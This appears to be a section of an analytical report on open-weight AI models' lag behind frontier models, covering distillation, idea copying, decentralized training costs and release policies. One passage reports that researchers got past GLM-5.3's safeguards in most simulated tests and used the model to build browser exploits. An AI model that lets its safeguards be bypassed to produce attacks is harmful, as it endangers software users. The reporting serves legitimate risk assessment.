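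Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that it can build complete, working attacks on its own. They say the first model able to do so was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before, though the two models may not be equally good at it.

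The estimates range from four to seven months because they cover different models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and because frontier performance is easier to match on short tasks than on long attacks. Frontier models also improved sharply between the ones AISI used for comparison and Epoch AI's October result.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Ergo

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figures, using a long-running index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and the day that open model's weights became public.

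| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by then, because a model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it.

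That growth explains much of the disagreement between estimates. For a series of open models,

average lag = lag at release + half the wait for the next model

Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27. If it met that date and no other open model overtook K3, the lag of open models would have grown from 95 days then to 195 days on November 4, when K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The average over that period would be 145 days, or nearly five months. A headline about a two-month gap can therefore be right even if a study finds a five-month average.

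Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. A delay of that length would more than double K3.1 Pro's current lag.

How far GLM-5.3 trails the leading models depends on the task. It ranked second to Fable 5 on a test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. But it was half a year behind in cybersecurity. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

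A fair estimate of open-weight models' average lag behind the frontier on public tests in late 2026 is four to seven months. The lag is likely longer on work that doesn't resemble those tests. On any of these measures, open-weight models are far ahead of Covenant-72B, which was three to four years behind the frontier when it came out.

### What a network must add

A network that downloads a model and trains it for a while ends up with a gap of

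G + g × t − d

where G is the model's gap at the start, g the frontier's yearly gain, t the training time in years and d the points that the network's training adds. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 2.3 points during a two-month run, so a network that adds less than that finishes further behind than it started.

A decentralized network that improves an open model also has to do better than it would by waiting for the developer's next release. Moonshot's best open model scored 148.2 in late January 2026, and its next one scored 151.6 in April. A network that spent those 12 weeks improving the January model would have needed to gain more than 3.4 points to beat the April model, which was free to download. INTELLECT-2's small gains over QwQ-32B suggest that this is hard to do for general ability. It is easier in a specialized field that the original developer has neglected.

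Size is another obstacle. Models in the Kimi K2 series have about a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 2 terabytes, so a machine needs at least 25 H100 chips just to hold one. Downloading an updated version at the 703 megabits per second that was typical of Pluralis's contributors would take

16 × 10¹² bits ÷ (703 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 22,800 seconds

or more than six hours. Even if reinforcement learning can tolerate rollouts that are eight steps old, each training step would have to last about 47 minutes. Sending fewer bits, or only the parameters that changed, would reduce this.

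Home graphics cards can only run models much smaller than the largest open ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer cards matched the frontier's performance within a year. A network of home computers therefore starts up to a year behind the frontier, while the largest open models trail the closed ones by a few months.

### Copying ideas

The companies that release open weights have to keep up too, with much less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of a frontier lab's computing power could keep up: invent new methods faster, replicate the lab's methods, or train on the outputs of the lab's models. It doubts that such developers invent faster.

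Replication can be quick, because it helps to know that something is possible. In late 2020 Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, but the company described the design only in outline. Within about seven months, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that the team used 64 chips for four weeks, or 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half the compute used for AlphaFold 2. Covenant-72B took over 300 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold, so a lack of chips would not have stopped a decentralized network from doing the same, but it would also have needed the biologists and engineers.

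Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek published R1 about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, though OpenAI had said little about how it trained the model. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took about ten times as much. Epoch has also heard second-hand that Anthropic built a working version within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

A follower loses time even if it learns a leader's method immediately. If its next training run takes three months, the frontier gains another 3.5 points in the meantime. The follower also has to find out which details matter, and MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research computing power for experiments. Economists find that knowledge leaks between companies, but the effect looks modest. By one estimate, when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's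 market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, especially since the leaders can also copy the followers.

Decentralized networks are also at a disadvantage in learning unpublished ideas. These spread when researchers change jobs or talk to friends at other labs, and people who leave frontier labs mostly join other labs or found well-funded start-ups.

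### How distillation works

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. In its strict form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. For one position in a text, the training loss is

loss = −Σ q(v) × ln p(v)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, where q(v) is the teacher's probability for v and p(v) is the student's. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

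Customers of a closed model usually see only the text it outputs. They then have to set q to 1 for the token the teacher generated and 0 for all the others, so the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Over many examples, this pushes the student in the same direction as training on the full probabilities would, because the teacher generates each token about as often as those probabilities imply. But it takes more examples, since each one shows only one of the ways the teacher might have continued. With an open-weight teacher, a network can use the full probabilities, provided that both models divide text into the same tokens.

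DeepSeek used R1 to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on competition math (AIME), easier math problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions with four choices (GPQA Diamond). R1's size in the table includes only the parameters it uses for each token.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
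|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student reached 91% of R1's score on competition math, and the smallest reached 36%. On the science questions, the smallest student scored only about 9 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of these differences disappear on the easier math test. A 7-billion-parameter student, about the largest that many home graphics cards can run comfortably, scored nearly a third lower than R1 on both harder tests.

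The training set was small, with about 800,000 examples and 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, one pass through it takes

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That comes to about $1,700 at the data center prices used earlier, not counting the cost of generating R1's answers. A decentralized project can therefore easily afford distillation, and at that price it hardly needs a network to do it.

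### How much computation distillation saves

Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the pretraining computation a model needs "several-fold", though probably not tenfold. The distilled Qwen models needed several times less than ordinary models with the same score on the science questions, and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Epoch AI finds the large gap between the two tests suspicious, because it suggests that distillation transfers some narrow skills much better than general ability.

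The broader evidence is less precise. Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only 56% of the time, although the difference is bigger on some benchmarks.

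Kimi K2.5 offers another rough check. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵, 11 times as much. At 9 points per tenfold increase, Kimi K2.5 should have scored 9.5 points below GPT-5, but it scored 148.2 against 150.0, only 1.8 points lower. Of the 7.7 points between the expected and actual gaps, 3.3 can be explained by Kimi K2.5's release nearly six months later, since better methods add about 7 points a year. The remaining 4.4 points equal a threefold reduction in the computation needed, which could come from distillation, copied ideas or good work at Moonshot. The estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative and both scores are uncertain by several points, so the result shows only that Epoch AI's estimate is plausible.

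A three- to fivefold saving is worth 4 to 6 points, which is a lot for a company like Moonshot that trails by about 8. It would barely help a network that pretrained its own model and trails by 43 points, so distillation is useful to such a network mainly as a finishing step on a downloaded model.

Distillation has limits besides the student model's size. Student models often do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse elsewhere, and OpenAI's mini models are weak at recalling facts. Learning to act in many settings also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, so a lab that is trying to catch up still needs training environments and chips.

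The teacher's behavior also limits what a student can learn. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on cyberattacks. That makes sense if American labs' public models refuse to write attacks, because their answers would give a student few examples. But GLM-5.3's cyber skills appeared only weeks later, so a developer outside the leading labs can evidently acquire them somehow.

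### If the labs cut off the supply of outputs

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so each account might have looked like an ordinary busy customer. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million of these exchanges. If they averaged 10,000 tokens each, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models.

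The labs have a commercial reason to stop others from copying their models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) points out that a near-frontier model that costs 40% less and can run on a company's own machines threatens the prices American labs can charge. A lab can block suspicious accounts or sell its best model only to selected customers. For security reasons, Anthropic limited early access to Mythos Preview to organizations that defend critical software.

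If distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of three to five, a follower without it would score 4 to 6 points lower. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that would add about four to five months to the lag of open-weight models, roughly doubling Epoch AI's estimate. The increase would be smaller if some distillation continued, which is likely while the labs sell access to millions of people.

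This would affect decentralized projects mostly through the models they download. They could still distill from open-weight teachers, which no company can cut off access to, but those teachers would be further behind the frontier than they are today.

### Whether companies will keep releasing weights

All the leading open-weight models come from companies with central clusters, and those companies often change their release policies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in 2024, but in April 2026 the company offered Muse Spark only through its own service, though it said it planned to release open versions eventually. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and two days later launched the closed GPT-5, which scores 9 points higher.

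Other companies have moved toward open weights. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1's success and opened the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Amazon published Ergo's weights on December 1, 2026. Opening a model is a good way for a company behind the leaders to win users, but the company has less reason to do so if it catches up and could charge for its best work.

Safety gives companies another reason to hold back their weights. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI called this the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Once the weights were public, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes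 with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers also found the model dangerous. They used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. If results like these lead governments to restrict open weights, several companies could stop releasing them at the same time.

Having several suppliers offers some protection if one of them stops releasing its best models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong models with open weights. But by June, two of them, Moonshot and Z.ai, had the best reputations among open-weight developers, according to Lambert (2026) in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*. If both closed their best models, the lag could rise to that of the next supplier. On Raschka's figures for December 3, relying on Ergo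 instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would nearly double the lag, from 93 days to 177.

### Who can claim a small lag as a success

A small lag is a success for people who want to use strong AI without depending on a frontier lab. They can adapt an open-weight model and run it on machines they choose, and the original developer can't take it away. This addresses part of the worry about concentrated power.

The size of the open-weight lag is not evidence that decentralized training works, because none of the models in these measurements came from a decentralized network. If every such network had shut down in 2024, the lag would be almost exactly what it is now. The credit belongs to Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Amazon.

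Decentralized networks also depend on companies to publish weights, without the companies depending on them in return. If companies stopped publishing, the existing models would remain available but fall a month further behind the frontier every month. To replace them, a network would have to pretrain its own. Repeating Kimi K2.5's final run would take 12 times as much computation as Covenant-72B and cost about $13 million in a data center. The decentralized start-ups could afford that, but not the experiments that preceded it. If the computation used in decentralized runs resumed growing 5-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level in March 2026, it would match that of Kimi K2.5's final run in the autumn of 2027, about 20 months after Moonshot released the model's weights.
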